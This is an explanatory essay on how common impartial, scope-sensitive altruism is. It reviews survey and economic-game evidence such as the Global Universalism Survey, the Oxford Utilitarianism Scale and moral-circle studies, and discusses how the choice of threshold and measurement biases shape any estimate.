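# How common impartial, scope-sensitive altruism is among people

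## What is being counted, and why the definition matters

Impartial, scope-sensitive altruism is the willingness to help others whoever and wherever they are, and to do more when more of them need help. Psychologists study it with questionnaires and small experiments, and economists study it with games in which people divide money. There is no settled figure for how many people have it.

Debates about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do nearly all the intellectual work people do, give one reason to estimate how common impartial, scope-sensitive altruism is. *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), an essay from Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, treats a very good future as a narrow target that people would have to aim at on purpose. If so, much depends on how many of those who hold resources after AGI would aim at it. The essay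 considers it unlikely that most people would. It suggests that a minority might be enough if it could trade with everyone else, and puts the floor for a useful minority at roughly one person in a million. The range between "most people" and "one in a million" is wide, and where an estimate falls within it depends in good part on what one counts.

### Five components

Ordinary speech uses "altruistic" for at least five different things. Each can occur without the others, as five invented people show.

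*Impartiality* means giving the same weight to people's interests whatever their relation to oneself. A housing officer is impartial in this sense if she treats her cousin's application like everyone else's and would be ashamed to do otherwise. She would still be impartial if she thought that animals and unborn generations had no claim on anybody, or if a scheme that housed twenty families pleased her as much as one that housed two hundred. She might also give away nothing of her own and never have considered whether something other than housing matters more.

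A person's *moral circle* is the set of beings whose interests that person thinks matter morally. A man whose circle includes octopuses and people born in the year 3000 may still put his daughter's piano lessons ahead of all of them. Breadth and impartiality therefore need separate measures, because someone can think a being counts without thinking it counts equally. The same man might be as upset by one stranded whale as by fifty, have never given up anything to help a whale, and have no wish to find out whether his views are right.

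*Scope sensitivity* is how strongly the value someone places on helping rises with the number of people helped. Someone can be highly scope-sensitive without being impartial. For example, a planner at a regional health authority always picks a programme that saves 300 residents over one that saves 290, but she doesn't count people outside the region, and she would move her own mother up the waiting list if she could. She also gives nothing to charity, and she uses her manual's definition of a good outcome without caring whether it is right.

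Another measure is *willingness to sacrifice*. A father gives a fifth of his salary and most of his Saturdays to his children's school and a hospice two streets away. By this measure he is easily the most generous of the five. But he would not send the money abroad, he has never asked how many people it helps, and he would think it an insult to the hospice if someone suggested a better use for it.

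The last component is *wanting to do whatever is in fact best*, which philosophers call motivation to do good *de dicto*. Someone can have this motive without reaching any of the conclusions that other people might expect it to produce. For example, a retired teacher might read ethics and change her mind when an argument is good. So far her reading has persuaded her that people's duties are to their family and village, and that the number of people affected doesn't matter morally. Her wish to act on her conclusions is also fairly weak, and she chooses a holiday instead whenever the two conflict.

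Real people also divide along these lines, though less neatly. *Mapping the Moral Architecture of Effective and Extraordinary Altruism* compares members of the public with two unusual groups. The first is effective altruists, who belong to a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to do as much good as possible with given resources. The second is "extraordinary altruists", the research term for people who took a large risk or made a large sacrifice for a stranger, in this case by donating an organ. The study treats the donation as radically impartial but not as an attempt to maximise impact. A donor has shown impartiality and an unusual willingness to make sacrifices, but we can't tell from the donation how she would weigh ten lives against a hundred.

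The most common of the five is probably willingness to make some sacrifice. In *Effective Altruism and the Human Mind*, Schubert and Caviola (2024) report that Americans donate about $500 billion a year, or 2% of gross domestic product, and that 23% of them volunteer. They distinguish how much people give from how effective it is, meaning how many lives a given quantity of resources saves or how much other good it does, and they argue that most of the help is far less effective than it could be. They also treat insensitivity to numbers and preference for people close by as separate obstacles, so a person could overcome one but not the other.

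Researchers divide this kind of altruism into different traits. Schubert and Caviola distinguish expansive altruism (willingness to help others, whether near or distant) from effectiveness-focus (willingness to choose the most effective way of helping). Expansive altruism therefore combines breadth of concern with willingness to make sacrifices. *Reasoning and empathy are not competing but complementary features of altruism* (Law, Syropoulos and colleagues, 2026) uses a different pair: "altruistic equity", which is impartial concern across social, spatial and temporal divides, and "altruistic effectiveness", which is a focus on maximising welfare for the greatest number. Some of its tasks deliberately combine the two, because in real life the most effective gift from a rich country often goes to a distant stranger. That is reasonable for the study's purpose, but a person could do well on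 such a task by caring about strangers or by caring about total welfare. Percentages from different scales do not estimate the same quantity, even when the scales have similar names.

### Four kinds of evidence

Agreement scales provide the easiest evidence to collect, since thousands of people can complete one in an afternoon. Respondents read a statement, such as one about duties to people they will never meet, and rate it from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). However, they don't have to choose between conflicting statements, so the same person can agree both that family comes first and that everyone matters equally.

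Hypothetical allocation questions force a choice, such as how to divide an imaginary sum between a local charity and a foreign one, or which of two groups to rescue. Because respondents can't give everything to both, their answers reveal priorities that an agreement scale can hide. However, respondents give up nothing of their own, whatever they answer.

Choices made with real money cost participants something, though usually not much, and often the experimenter gave them the money a few minutes earlier. Such choices are better evidence of a person's priorities than of how much she would give up for them. The attitude-behaviour gap is the difference between what people endorse in a survey and what they do when they have to give something up. An estimate of how many altruists there are can be much lower when it is based on behaviour instead of survey answers.

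Life records are the fourth kind, and include years of donations, a choice of career or the donation of a kidney. They clearly show a sacrifice, but the motive is uncertain, since a monthly gift to a malaria charity may come from impartial concern, a friend's enthusiasm or a payroll scheme the donor forgot about. Records also miss people who would have given but had no money, or who wanted to donate an organ but were ruled out by their medical history.

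Law and colleagues used several of these side by side, with 119 effective altruists, 65 people who had donated an organ to a stranger and 176 members of the public. On average, the effective altruists reported giving away 15.6% of their income, the organ donors 10.5% and the public 3.7%. Self-reports about behaviour are more concrete than answers on an attitude scale but less reliable than records, so the researchers added laboratory tasks to support the income figures. The organ donations did not need that support.

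A standard deviation is the typical distance between individuals and their group's average. In the public group above, the standard deviation of giving was 5.4 percentage points, larger than the average of 3.7. Nobody can give less than nothing, so a spread that wide means that a few people gave a lot and most gave less than the average. A correlation coefficient, written *r*, runs from −1 to 1 and measures how closely two measures move together, with 0 meaning that a person's score on one doesn't help predict their score on the other. A strong correlation doesn't show that altruism is common, because scores on an altruism scale can correlate well with donations even in a population where nearly everyone donates very little.

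### Why survey figures for rare traits tend to run high

Some respondents agree with statements regardless of their content, a habit called acquiescence or yea-saying. Others adjust their answers to look good, which is called social desirability bias and is especially likely when people are asked about their own generosity. If agreeing with every item on a scale counts as altruism, both habits raise the score.

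The choice of sample also matters, because students, paid online survey-takers and members of a movement all differ from the general public. Law and colleagues recruited altruists because they were exceptional, so their study can show what such people are like but can't be used to estimate how common they are.

An additional problem with online "opt-in" samples, whose members sign themselves up, is that many pay for each completed survey and attract people who click through for the reward. According to Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, the resulting errors can be particularly large on questions about rare attitudes and behaviours. *No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls* (Mercer, 2026) reports a survey of 11,114 American adults in which 10% claimed to have visited the International Space Station, 8% to have served on a type of icebreaker of which only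 two were ever built, and 6% to use a social media platform that the researchers had made up. In all, 18% made at least one of four such claims. Before any screening, 7% answered "yes" to at least ten of fifteen yes/no questions, many of them about uncommon characteristics. In an earlier Pew comparison, the equivalent figure was 8% for opt-in samples and between 1% and 2% for panels recruited at random.

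Suppose that 2% of a population really has some demanding form of altruism, and that 7% of the sample are yea-sayers who all score above the cut-off. The survey would then report about 9%, and nearly four in five of the apparent altruists would be yea-sayers. Removing everyone who failed a trap question brought Mercer's yea-saying figure down to 1%. At that level, the same survey would report 3%, which is still 50% higher than the true rate.

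When a trait is rare, far more people can be wrongly counted as having it than as lacking it, so careless survey answers mostly inflate the estimate. For a trait that half the population has, these errors partly cancel. A figure of a few percent from an unscreened opt-in sample is therefore best read as an upper limit, and the true share may be much lower. Some scrupulous people may underrate themselves because they fall short of their own standards, but this bias would have to be strong to offset the overcount.

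### No percentage without a threshold

Even if a sample were representative and its respondents honest, the number of altruists would depend on what score counts as altruistic. Blanton and Jaccard (2006), in *Arbitrary Metrics in Psychology*, call a metric arbitrary when nobody knows where a given score places a person on the underlying trait, or how large a difference in that trait one point represents. Their example converts height in feet to a score by adding 200 and multiplying by 40. The score is as accurate as the original measurement, but a reader can't interpret a score of 8,400 without knowing that a newborn scores 8,060, a grown man 8,240 and a one-storey house 8,800.

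A 6 out of 7 on an altruism scale has the same problem as that 8,400. Blanton and Jaccard warn against assuming that a high score proves a high level of the trait, or that the midpoint of a scale is truly neutral. The same person would score higher on a scale with milder items. Converting scores to percentiles does not help, since a tenth of any population is in its top tenth, however generous or selfish that population is. A score becomes meaningful when it is linked to events, for example by finding the score at which people start to give away a tenth of their income.

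Most psychological traits vary by degree rather than dividing people into distinct kinds. *Dimensions over categories* (Haslam, McGrath and colleagues, 2020) pooled 317 findings from studies that tested whether people's scores looked more like simulated data from a smooth spread or from separate groups. Findings that favored a smooth spread outnumbered those that favored separate groups by five to one. Six conditions were the most plausible exceptions, including autism, problem gambling and alcohol use disorder, and none is a moral disposition. Altruism could still be an exception, but it is reasonable to assume at the start that people have more or less of each component, with no gap in the distribution that would give a natural place to draw the line between altruists and everyone else.

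How common a trait like that is depends on the cutoff. The table gives the share of people who score above a given cutoff if scores follow a bell curve, first for one trait and then for two at once.

| Bar | One trait | Two traits, uncorrelated | Two traits, *r* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The average | 50% | 25% | 33% |
| One standard deviation above | 16% | 2.5% | 6% |
| Two standard deviations above | 2.3% | 0.05% | 0.4% |

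The people are the same in every row. Requiring more components has an equally large effect. If all five were independent, about one person in 10,000 would be at least one standard deviation above average on every one of them, compared with 16% if they were perfectly correlated. The correlations between components therefore matter as much to the final count as the level of any one component, and a headline figure can't be interpreted without its list of components and their cut-offs.

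The right threshold depends on the purpose of the count. For a charity looking for new donors, a mild leaning may be enough. Forethought uses a stricter threshold, counting only people whose motivation would lead them to spend most of the resources they control on promoting the good. This threshold concerns behaviour in circumstances nobody has yet been in, and it does not correspond to any obvious point on a seven-point scale. The components may also matter in different proportions than in everyday life, since giving away most of a vast fortune need not involve the sacrifice that giving away most of a salary does. At the low end of Forethought's range, surveys are not useful. If one person in a million qualified, a random sample as large as Mercer's would have about a one-in-ninety chance of including even one, while nearly two thousand respondents in his actual sample failed a trap question.

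## Treating strangers the same as one's own group

Unlike most psychological traits, impartiality has a natural threshold, which is giving strangers the same weight as one's own group. Economists test for this by asking people to divide money between two other people. In the largest such study, which covered 60 countries, about a quarter of respondents divided the money equally every time. But people can also divide money equally for other reasons, so the share who are impartial may be much lower.

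### Equal weights in an equation

Economists describe a person's preferences with a utility function, a formula that gives a higher number to outcomes she likes better. Cappelen, Enke and Tungodden (2025), in *Universalism*, use one in which she cares about her own consumption and, to varying degrees, about other people's:

U = u(her own consumption) + a₁ × u(person 1's consumption) + a₂ × u(person 2's consumption) + …

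The function u converts money into benefit. It flattens as it rises, because an extra $100 does more for someone who has little than for someone who has a lot. Each *a* is an altruism weight, which is 0 if she doesn't care what happens to that person and 1 if his benefit matters to her as much as her own. She is impartial among other people if all their weights are equal.

Now suppose that she has to divide a fixed sum between a member of her own group (G) and a stranger (S), and can keep none of it. She should move money towards G until the last dollar for G adds exactly as much to her utility as the last dollar for S. If u is a logarithm, the benefit of one more dollar is 1 divided by the amount the recipient is already getting, so the two sides balance when a_G / x_G = a_S / x_S, where x is the amount each person receives. Rearranging gives G's share of the money:

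a_G / (a_G + a_S)

An American who gives $700 of $1,000 to a compatriot and $300 to a foreigner therefore weighs the foreigner's interests about 43% as much as the compatriot's.

The 43% figure assumes that the benefit of money is logarithmic. If the benefit levelled off faster, for example as u = −1/x, the same $700 would imply weights of 49 to 9, and the foreigner would count for only 18% as much. An equal split implies equal weights on either curve, so a count of people who split equally is more reliable than an estimate of how partial everyone else is.

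The formula also leaves out how much someone cares about other people in general. Someone with weights of 0.9 and 0.9 splits the money equally, and so does someone with weights of 0.01 and 0.01. Cappelen and colleagues point this out, and they use a separate word, *universalism*, for how equally someone divides money between a member of her own group and a stranger, so a person who cares very little about others can still be fully universalist.

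### The Global Universalism Survey

The polling company Gallup included the economists' questions in its 2020 World Poll. It interviewed 63,788 people in countries that hold 85% of the world's population. The interviews were by telephone, except in India and Pakistan, where they were in person. Gallup chose respondents at random and weighted the results to match each country's population, so the survey avoids the main problems of opt-in samples.

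The interviewer asked each respondent to imagine having earned $1,000, or a comparable sum in local currency, and having to divide it between two other people with the same standard of living. In two of the questions, respondents chose how to divide the money between a random stranger from their own country and someone closer to them. The closer person was a relative, a friend, a neighbour, someone of the same religion or someone of the same ethnic background, and each respondent got two of these five versions at random. Everyone then divided another $1,000 between a stranger from their own country and a stranger from anywhere in the world. The economists averaged the two domestic answers, then averaged the result with the foreign answer. Scores run from 0, when the closer person always gets everything, to 100, when the more distant person does, and equal splits score 50.

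The average score was 37. Respondents split the money equally in half of all decisions and gave everything to the closer person in 15%. About 26% of respondents split the money equally every time, while 17% gave the more distant person at most a fifth of it. Most of the rest favoured their own side without giving it everything. In 55 of the 60 countries, people favoured relatives most, and friends usually came next. People also favoured compatriots over foreigners by a fairly wide margin, even though a random compatriot is a stranger too.

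If half of all decisions are equal splits and people answered each question independently, one respondent in eight would split equally three times in a row by chance. About twice that share did so, so some people lean consistently towards equality. But the correlation between a person's domestic and foreign answers was only 0.32, and many people who treat a neighbour and an unknown compatriot alike would still favour the compatriot over a foreigner.

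The average share of the money that people gave to the more distant person ranged from about 26% in China, India and Israel to 46% in Ethiopia. It was relatively high in sub-Saharan Africa and Latin America, and low in East Asia, South Asia and Eastern Europe. Western Europeans were especially even-handed between compatriots and foreigners, while people in East Asia, North Africa and the Middle East were more even-handed among their compatriots. But country of residence accounts for only 8.4% of the variation between individuals. Some of the rest is measurement error, but a large part probably reflects real differences between people who live in the same country.

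The economists also tested whether people who favour their own group think they ought to. They asked a random half of the respondents how they would divide the money if they did what they thought was morally right. The closer person's average share was 63.4% under the ordinary wording and only 0.6 percentage points lower under the moral one. Telling some respondents to assume that the two recipients were equally good people made no statistically significant difference. In VoxEU's *Moral universalism*, a summary for a wider audience, the economists conclude that most of the variation reflects disagreement about what is right. Many people apparently believe in special duties to family, friends or country, and are not failing to live up to an impartial ideal.

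People have little reason to fall short of their ideals when answering a hypothetical question, so the gap between principle and practice might be wider if the money and the cousin were real. The result still matters for what people would do with a vast fortune, since someone who thinks her relatives should come first has no reason to change her mind once she is rich.

### Who divides the money more equally

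Younger people and women were somewhat more universalist, in rich and poor countries alike. Respondents above their country's median age gave the more distant person 1.9 percentage points less than younger respondents, and 80-year-olds gave 4.7 points less than 20-year-olds. Men gave 2.1 points less than women. People in the top two-fifths of their country's income distribution were slightly less universalist than everyone else. People who belonged to a religious denomination were also slightly less universalist, by 1.2 points on average and by more in the rich West.

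The link between education and universalism depends on where people live. Before seeing the data, Cappelen and colleagues predicted that graduates and city-dwellers would be more universalist, because earlier Western studies had found this. They were in rich Western countries, but in low- and middle-income countries the relationship was reversed. In rich countries outside the West, such as Japan and South Korea, a degree made no clear difference. This suggests that education does not make people more impartial everywhere. Something particular to Western universities may make students more universalist, or these universities may attract people who already are.

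There are several theories about why countries differ. One is that people favour relatives more where production and trade have long run through extended families. Another is based on irrigation, which requires close cooperation between neighbouring farmers. A third is that the medieval Western Church broke up large kin groups, which would make Christian societies more universalist. The table gives the correlation of each factor with a country's average universalism, before and after adjusting for income per head.

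| Country characteristic | Correlation | Adjusted for income |
|---|---|---|
| Tightness of ancestral kinship ties | −0.18 | −0.42 |
| Rate of cousin marriage (log) | −0.32 | −0.44 |
| Ancestral reliance on irrigation | −0.33 | −0.38 |
| Christian share of the population | 0.45 | 0.55 |
| Democracy score | 0.22 | 0.42 |

All five correlations are in the predicted direction, although the unadjusted ones for kinship and democracy are not statistically significant. The data cover at most 60 countries, and the characteristics tend to occur together, so these correlations can't show which factor, if any, is the cause.

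To examine democracy more closely, the economists compared age groups within countries. Because countries moved into and out of democracy at different times, the young have spent more of their lives under it than the old in some countries and less in others. A one-standard-deviation increase in lifetime experience of democracy went with a 0.08-standard-deviation increase in universalism. Among migrants living in the same country, those born in more democratic countries were also more universalist, but only on the domestic questions, not the foreign one. The effect is small, the economists had not planned these analyses in advance, and the age-group result is statistically significant only with a correction they made to some of the answers. Income per head had a slightly negative correlation with universalism (−0.24), so the survey does not support many psychologists' expectation that rich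 countries would be unusually universalist.

### What the 26% includes

No respondent answered all six questions. Each heard two of the five domestic versions, so about 60% never had to choose between a relative and a stranger, the choice where favouritism was strongest. Anyone who would split equally in all six cases would also do so in any three, so the share who would split equally in all six is at most 26%, and probably well below that.

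An equal split may also come from a rule of dividing things evenly, or from a wish to finish the telephone interview quickly. Distinguishing a rule-follower from someone who weighs interests equally would require recipients with unequal needs, but respondents were told to assume that both had the same standard of living. If the compatriot instead lived on $30,000 a year and the foreigner on $1,000, someone with equal weights and a logarithmic u would give the foreigner all of the $1,000 being divided, because he would benefit far more from it. A rule-follower would still give them $500 each, which would maximize weighted benefits only if she weighted the compatriot about twenty times as heavily as the foreigner.

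The same example shows that a person can fail the survey's test and still do a lot for distant strangers. If she weights the compatriot over the foreigner by 7 to 3, she too would give the poor foreigner everything, because the difference in need is much larger than her bias. Many people may do little for distant strangers because they don't compare benefits at all, and a question about two equally well-off recipients can't detect this.

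Respondents also had to give away all the money, so the 26% includes people who would never give a stranger anything of their own. The figure is therefore a poor guide to what people do with a salary, though it may be a better guide to what they would do with a fortune too large to spend on themselves.

Some answers looked like mistakes. In 11% of decisions, the respondent gave less to the closer person than to the stranger. Among people who did this, those who gave strangers the most were the least likely to report having helped a stranger in the past month. Among everyone else, people who were more generous in the survey were more likely to report having helped. Cappelen and colleagues concluded that many of the people who favored strangers had misunderstood the question or that the interviewer had swapped the amounts, and they reversed the answers of 4,328 respondents (6.8%). Most often,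 these respondents had given everything to the more distant person every time. The correction can't have changed the 26%, since it applies only to people who gave the stranger more than half, and reversing their answers leaves the stranger with less than half. It could have changed the 17% at the other end, because people recorded as giving everything to strangers are now counted as giving them nothing.

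To check that the score measures something real, the economists compared it with answers to the same question about helping a stranger. A score of 50 (equal splits) rather than 0 (everything to the closer person) was associated with a 6 percentage point higher probability of having helped a stranger. That difference is small for opposite ends of the normal range, partly because helping also depends on whether a stranger happened to need help and on how altruistic someone is overall, which the score leaves out by design. The check is not fully independent, because the economists used the helping question to decide which answers to reverse, but they report very similar results with the original answers.

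Evidence from the United States is more encouraging. In earlier work that Cappelen and colleagues cite, people's answers to hypothetical questions correlated strongly with their decisions about real money, and universalists gave less to local organisations and more to national and international ones. In the global survey, universalists were also more supportive of helping the poor abroad and protecting the global environment. In low- and middle-income countries, however, universalism scores predicted very little about people's politics.

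Respondents may also have split the money equally to seem fair. The economists argue that this is a smaller risk by telephone than in person. They add that universalist countries have a smaller gap between trust in people's own circle and trust in outsiders, which would be hard to explain if the scores reflected only a wish to seem fair. A bias that affected everybody equally would not change the differences between people and between countries, which are the economists' main interest, but it would inflate the share of people counted as impartial. The 26% is therefore best read as an upper limit on the share of people who are impartial among other humans. Whether they would extend the same concern to animals or future generations is a separate question.

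### A scale built around sacrifice

Kahane, Everett and colleagues (2017), in *Beyond Sacrificial Harm*, approached impartiality from moral philosophy. Their Oxford Utilitarianism Scale measures how far ordinary people lean towards utilitarianism, the theory that the right act is whichever produces the most well-being, with everyone counted equally. One part of the scale concerns harming some people in order to help more. It has little to do with the other part, *impartial beneficence*, which measures support for impartial and self-sacrificing help (the correlation between them was 0.14 or lower among ordinary respondents, but 0.75 among experts in moral philosophy). Respondents rate five statements about impartial beneficence on a seven-point agreement scale. In paraphrase, they are:

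- Someone who can save a life in an emergency only by losing a leg has a moral duty to lose it.
- We should feel obliged to give a kidney to a person whose kidneys have failed, since one is enough to stay healthy.
- People should care equally about the well-being of every human being and should not favour those close to them.
- Failing to help someone is as wrong as actively harming them.
- It is wrong to keep money one doesn't really need when an effective cause could do a great deal of good with it.

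Three of the five statements are about giving up something of one's own, and only the one about caring equally is directly about favouritism. It is also the one most weakly related to the rest. A factor loading measures how strongly an item reflects what a set of items has in common, with 1 as the usual maximum. The statement about caring equally had loadings of 0.44 and 0.38 in the two samples, compared with 0.78 and 0.74 for the one about kidneys. While developing the scale, the researchers also dropped a statement that helping people in a faraway country is just as important as helping people in one's own neighbourhood, because its loading was too low. They cut another statement that it would be better to save three strangers' children than one's own child. The resulting score mostly reflects how much a person thinks morality demands of her, so someone who treats everyone alike but thinks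 that nobody has to give up a kidney would score low.

Kahane and colleagues gave the scale to 960 people and then to another 282, all from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. The average scores were 3.75 and 3.65, a little below the neutral midpoint of 4. In the larger sample, 39% scored above the midpoint, compared with 35% in the smaller one. The researchers considered a score of 5 or more a better sign of a real leaning, and 16% of each sample scored that high. If scores follow a bell curve with the same average and spread, about 3% of people would reach 6.

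These samples are much less representative than Gallup's. About four-fifths of the participants had been to college, and none of them came from a random sample of the public. The researchers excluded people who failed attention checks, but agreeing with any of the five statements raises the score, so any remaining participants who tend to agree regardless of content would inflate it. The statements also concern duties rather than behavior, so the scale can overstate or understate a person's altruism. Someone who agrees that we should all feel obliged to donate a kidney may not donate one, and someone who has given a kidney to a stranger would score lower if she believed she had no duty to do so. Scores did correlate at 0.40 with the amount participants said they would give when they imagined a $100 bonus that they could keep or donate to a charity for people in poor countries.

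The results on religion show how this scale differs from the money questions. Religious people scored slightly higher on impartial beneficence (*r* = 0.15), but in the Global Universalism Survey they gave less to the more distant person. The two studies measured religion differently and drew on very different populations, but their findings are compatible, since a religion can teach both sacrifice and loyalty to fellow believers. It would therefore make no sense to average the 26% who split money equally with the 16% who scored at least 5 on the scale. If both percentages applied to the same population, they would give a rough idea of how many people meet both standards. That share would be about 4% if the traits were unrelated, and 16% if everyone who scored at least 5 also split money equally.

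Researchers have translated the scale into many languages, but they still can't reliably rank countries with it. *Structural Validity Evidence for the Oxford Utilitarianism Scale Across 15 Languages* (Oshiro, McAuliffe and colleagues, 2024) compared 14 translations with the American English version, using data from a large international study. To compare averages, researchers must first show that people with the same underlying attitude would give the same answers in both languages, a property called scalar invariance. Otherwise a higher average in Turkish might only mean that a statement sounds milder in Turkish. None of the translations met this standard. Eight of them, including the Chinese and German ones, failed even the most basic test, whether the statements group together in the same way. Five others (French, Italian, Slovak, Spanish and Turkish) passed that test and a further one,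 which checks that each statement is as closely tied to the underlying attitude as it is in English.

Comparisons within one language may be safer. Pascual-Soler, Berrios-Riquelme and colleagues (2025), in *Oxford Utilitarianism Scale*, gave a Spanish version of the scale to 3,427 people in Spain, Chile and Colombia and found it worked the same way in all three countries. For wider comparisons, the money questions are a better guide, because an equal split is the same answer in any language, even if people have different reasons for choosing it.

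## How far moral concern reaches: foreigners, animals, future people and AI

Every recipient in the Global Universalism Survey was a living human being. Someone who always divided the money equally may still think that animals don't matter, or may never have considered what they owe to people born 300 years from now. To study these questions, psychologists ask people which beings they include in their moral circle.

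### Being in the circle and counting equally

The philosopher Peter Singer popularised the image of a moral circle in *The Expanding Circle* (1981). He treated each being as either inside the circle or outside it, and *Moral expansiveness short form* recounts that early psychological studies did the same. Some asked people to circle the beings they included or cross out those they didn't. This makes it easy to count the beings someone includes, but hides how much weight she gives each one. A woman who thinks it wrong to torture a hen and a woman who thinks the hen's pain matters as much as her son's would both circle the hen.

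Graham and colleagues (2017) suggest that people tend to think they should care more for those close to them than for strangers, but also that they should extend their concern as far as they can. Most people probably feel this conflict. Different people settle it differently, and the same person may settle it differently in different situations.

### Sorting thirty beings into four rings

To measure both reach and weight, Crimston, Bain and colleagues (2016), in *Moral expansiveness*, created the Moral Expansiveness Scale. Respondents sort 30 entries, three from each of ten categories: family and friends, the respondent's own group, other groups, revered people, stigmatised people, villains, high-sentience animals, low-sentience animals, plants, and the environment. (Sentience is the capacity to have good and bad experiences.) Each entry goes into one of four rings:

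- **Inner circle (3 points):** deserves the highest concern, and the respondent has a moral obligation to ensure its welfare.
- **Outer circle (2 points):** deserves moderate concern, with a much weaker sense of obligation.
- **Fringes (1 point):** deserves minimal concern, with no obligation or personal responsibility.
- **Outside (0 points):** deserves no concern, and feeling any would be extreme or nonsensical.

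Totals run from 0 to 90. Three samples of Americans recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk averaged 44 (117 people), 54 (119 people) and 45 (289 people), each with a standard deviation of 12 to 13. The researchers recruited the first two samples in the same way, yet the ten-point difference between them is much too large to be chance, so it would be unwise to rely on any one of these averages.

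In the first sample, family and friends ranked highest, with little disagreement among respondents. Respondents' own group came next, followed by revered people, stigmatised people and other groups. High-sentience animals ranked above the environment, low-sentience animals and plants. Villains came last. Ranking villains below plants, which presumably can't suffer, is far from counting everyone's suffering equally.

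A person's total score combines how many beings she cares about with how much she cares about each. The table gives the totals for four invented respondents.

| Placement of the 30 entries | Total |
|---|---|
| Everything in the fringes | 30 |
| Half in the inner circle, half outside | 45 |
| All 24 people and animals in the outer circle, the rest outside | 48 |
| All 24 people and animals in the inner circle, the rest outside | 72 |

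The first respondent gives every entry on the list some moral concern, yet she scores well below average. The second excludes half the list and gets a typical score. The third gives every person and animal the same weight, but her total is almost the same as the second respondent's. To count impartial people, a researcher would have to look at how much each person's ratings vary across entries.

### Students in 36 countries

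*Moral expansiveness around the world* (Kirkland, Crimston and colleagues, 2023) analysed the answers of 6,665 people recruited through universities in 36 countries. Their average score for breadth of moral concern was 45.9, almost exactly the midpoint of the scale, with a standard deviation of 13.2. Women scored about 1.4 points higher than men. Economic conservatives and people who saw a wide gap between rich and poor in their country scored a little lower. People who were more trusting than their compatriots scored slightly higher.

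None of these differences is large. Age, sex, social status, political views and four characteristics of the country together explained less than 2% of the variation in scores. Country of residence explained about 4%, roughly half as much as in the Global Universalism Survey, and neither national income nor democracy had a clear relationship with the score. But the participants were 22 years old on average and came disproportionately from richer countries. A student in Uganda may have more in common with a student in Peru than with a Ugandan farmer, so the real differences between countries could be larger.

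These figures give a rough upper limit on how many people weigh all sentient beings equally. Almost everyone in Crimston and colleagues' first sample put family and friends in the inner circle. Anyone who does that and ranks no person or animal lower must also put the other 21 people and animals there, for a total score of at least 72. If scores follow a bell curve, between 2% and 3% of Kirkland and colleagues' participants scored that high. Some of them must have reached 72 by including plants and ecosystems while leaving out one or two villains. Someone could also put both her daughter and a stranger in the inner circle while caring far more about her daughter. The share who give equal weight to every sentient being is therefore probably smaller than 2%, at least among students.

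### Feeling part of humanity

The Identification With All Humanity scale, which McFarland, Webb and Brown published in 2012, measures concern for foreigners. It has nine questions, each answered from 1 to 5 for three groups: people in the respondent's community, people in her country, and all humans everywhere. One question is how much she identifies with each group, meaning how much she feels part of it, loves it and is concerned for it. McFarland and his colleagues think of high scorers as people who regard all of humanity as their own group. According to The Psychologist, the British Psychological Society's magazine, they expected neglected or spoiled children to be less likely to become such people, and children raised with affection and little punishment to be more likely.

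An obvious threshold on the scale is identifying with all humans at least as strongly as with one's country. But someone who answers 1 throughout would meet it, just as someone with tiny altruism weights can divide $1,000 equally. A person can also answer 5 for both groups and still give all her spare money to compatriots.

*Ideological differences in the expanse of the moral circle* (Waytz, Iyer and colleagues, 2019) used answers to the scale from 14,178 visitors to YourMorals.org, a research website. Conservatism correlated at 0.28 with identifying with one's country and at −0.34 with identifying with all humanity. We can't tell from these correlations how many people reach the threshold. A count from this sample would also overstate the share in the general public, because three-quarters of the visitors were liberals and 14% were conservatives.

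### Future people and AI

The Moral Expansiveness Scale's original categories don't include future people or machines. *Ideological differences in moral concern reflect circle expansion, not inversion* (2026), a study led by Kyle Fiore Law and Stylianos Syropoulos, used versions that do. It analysed answers from a nationally representative sample of 1,000 Americans, from 3,201 people in earlier online studies, and from 899 new participants with roughly equal numbers of liberals, moderates and conservatives.

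*Viral heatmap meme gets it wrong* (Dolan, 2026) reports that the 3,201 online participants rated artificial intelligence, including supercomputers, far below their friends and families. Conservatives showed slightly more concern for AI than liberals did, although liberals showed more for nature and marginalised people. The 899 new participants also rated future generations. When they divided 100 points of concern among all the categories, liberals gave future generations more than conservatives did.

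An average rating doesn't show how many people give distant generations the same weight as people alive today, and the phrase "future generations" makes the answers hard to interpret because one respondent may be thinking of her grandchildren and another of people 10,000 years from now. Suppose someone discounts people's interests by 1% for each year between now and their birth. She would sincerely say that future people matter, but she would count a person born in 30 years about three-quarters as much as someone alive today, and a person born in 500 years less than 1% as much. She might give the same answer on a four-point scale as someone who applied no discount, yet the two would want to spend very different amounts on preventing a disaster in 2526.

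Answers about AI are also difficult to interpret because people may exclude it from moral concern for very different reasons. *Predicting the moral consideration of artificial intelligences*, a paper from the Sentience Institute, explains that people typically grant moral standing to beings they think can experience the world, and that scholars have proposed sentience as a condition for entering the moral circle. One person may therefore leave a supercomputer or an ant outside the circle because she thinks it can't feel anything, and would move it inward if someone convinced her otherwise. Another may leave it outside even if he is certain that it is in pain. A survey that asked people to assume that the machine or the ant could suffer would distinguish between them. Their answers would also better predict how they would treat AI systems in the future, when evidence about machine sentience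 may have changed.

### Whether a wider circle means less concern at its centre

Waytz and colleagues asked 131 Americans to divide 100 "moral units", described as a currency to spend on others, among 16 categories ranging from immediate family to "all things in existence". The categories did not overlap, so units for all mammals did not include any for humans. The more conservative respondents were, the more they gave to humans (*r* = 0.32), while liberals came closer to an even split between humans and everything else. Respondents gave nearly the same answers for how they actually divide their concern as for how a person ideally should. Cappelen and colleagues found much the same when they asked people to divide money in the morally right way.

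With only 100 units, anyone who gives more to animals has to give less to people. To remove that limit, the researchers told 263 other Americans that they could hand out as many units as they liked. Totals ranged from 10 to 10⁵³. Liberals still gave a larger share to nonhumans, but the correlation between conservatism and the share given to humans was much weaker, at 0.14. Liberals and conservatives did not differ significantly in how many units they gave to humans, to nonhumans or in total.

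The best-known result comes from a third task. The first group also saw a diagram of 16 concentric rings, one for each category, and clicked on the ring that showed how far their moral circle extended. The instructions explained that choosing a ring meant including all the rings inside it, so anyone who clicked on the ring for all living things was also including their family. The researchers plotted the clicks as two heatmaps. Liberals' clicks were mostly further out and conservatives' further in.

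Many people have misread the maps as showing how liberals and conservatives divide their concern. A writer for Patheos, a religion website, described the liberals as making "minimal allocations to close family". The original caption encourages this mistake by calling the maps a picture of the "highest moral allocation". Dolan reports that right-wing commentators and the US Department of Homeland Security have used the maps to claim that liberals care more about strangers and animals than about their friends and families.

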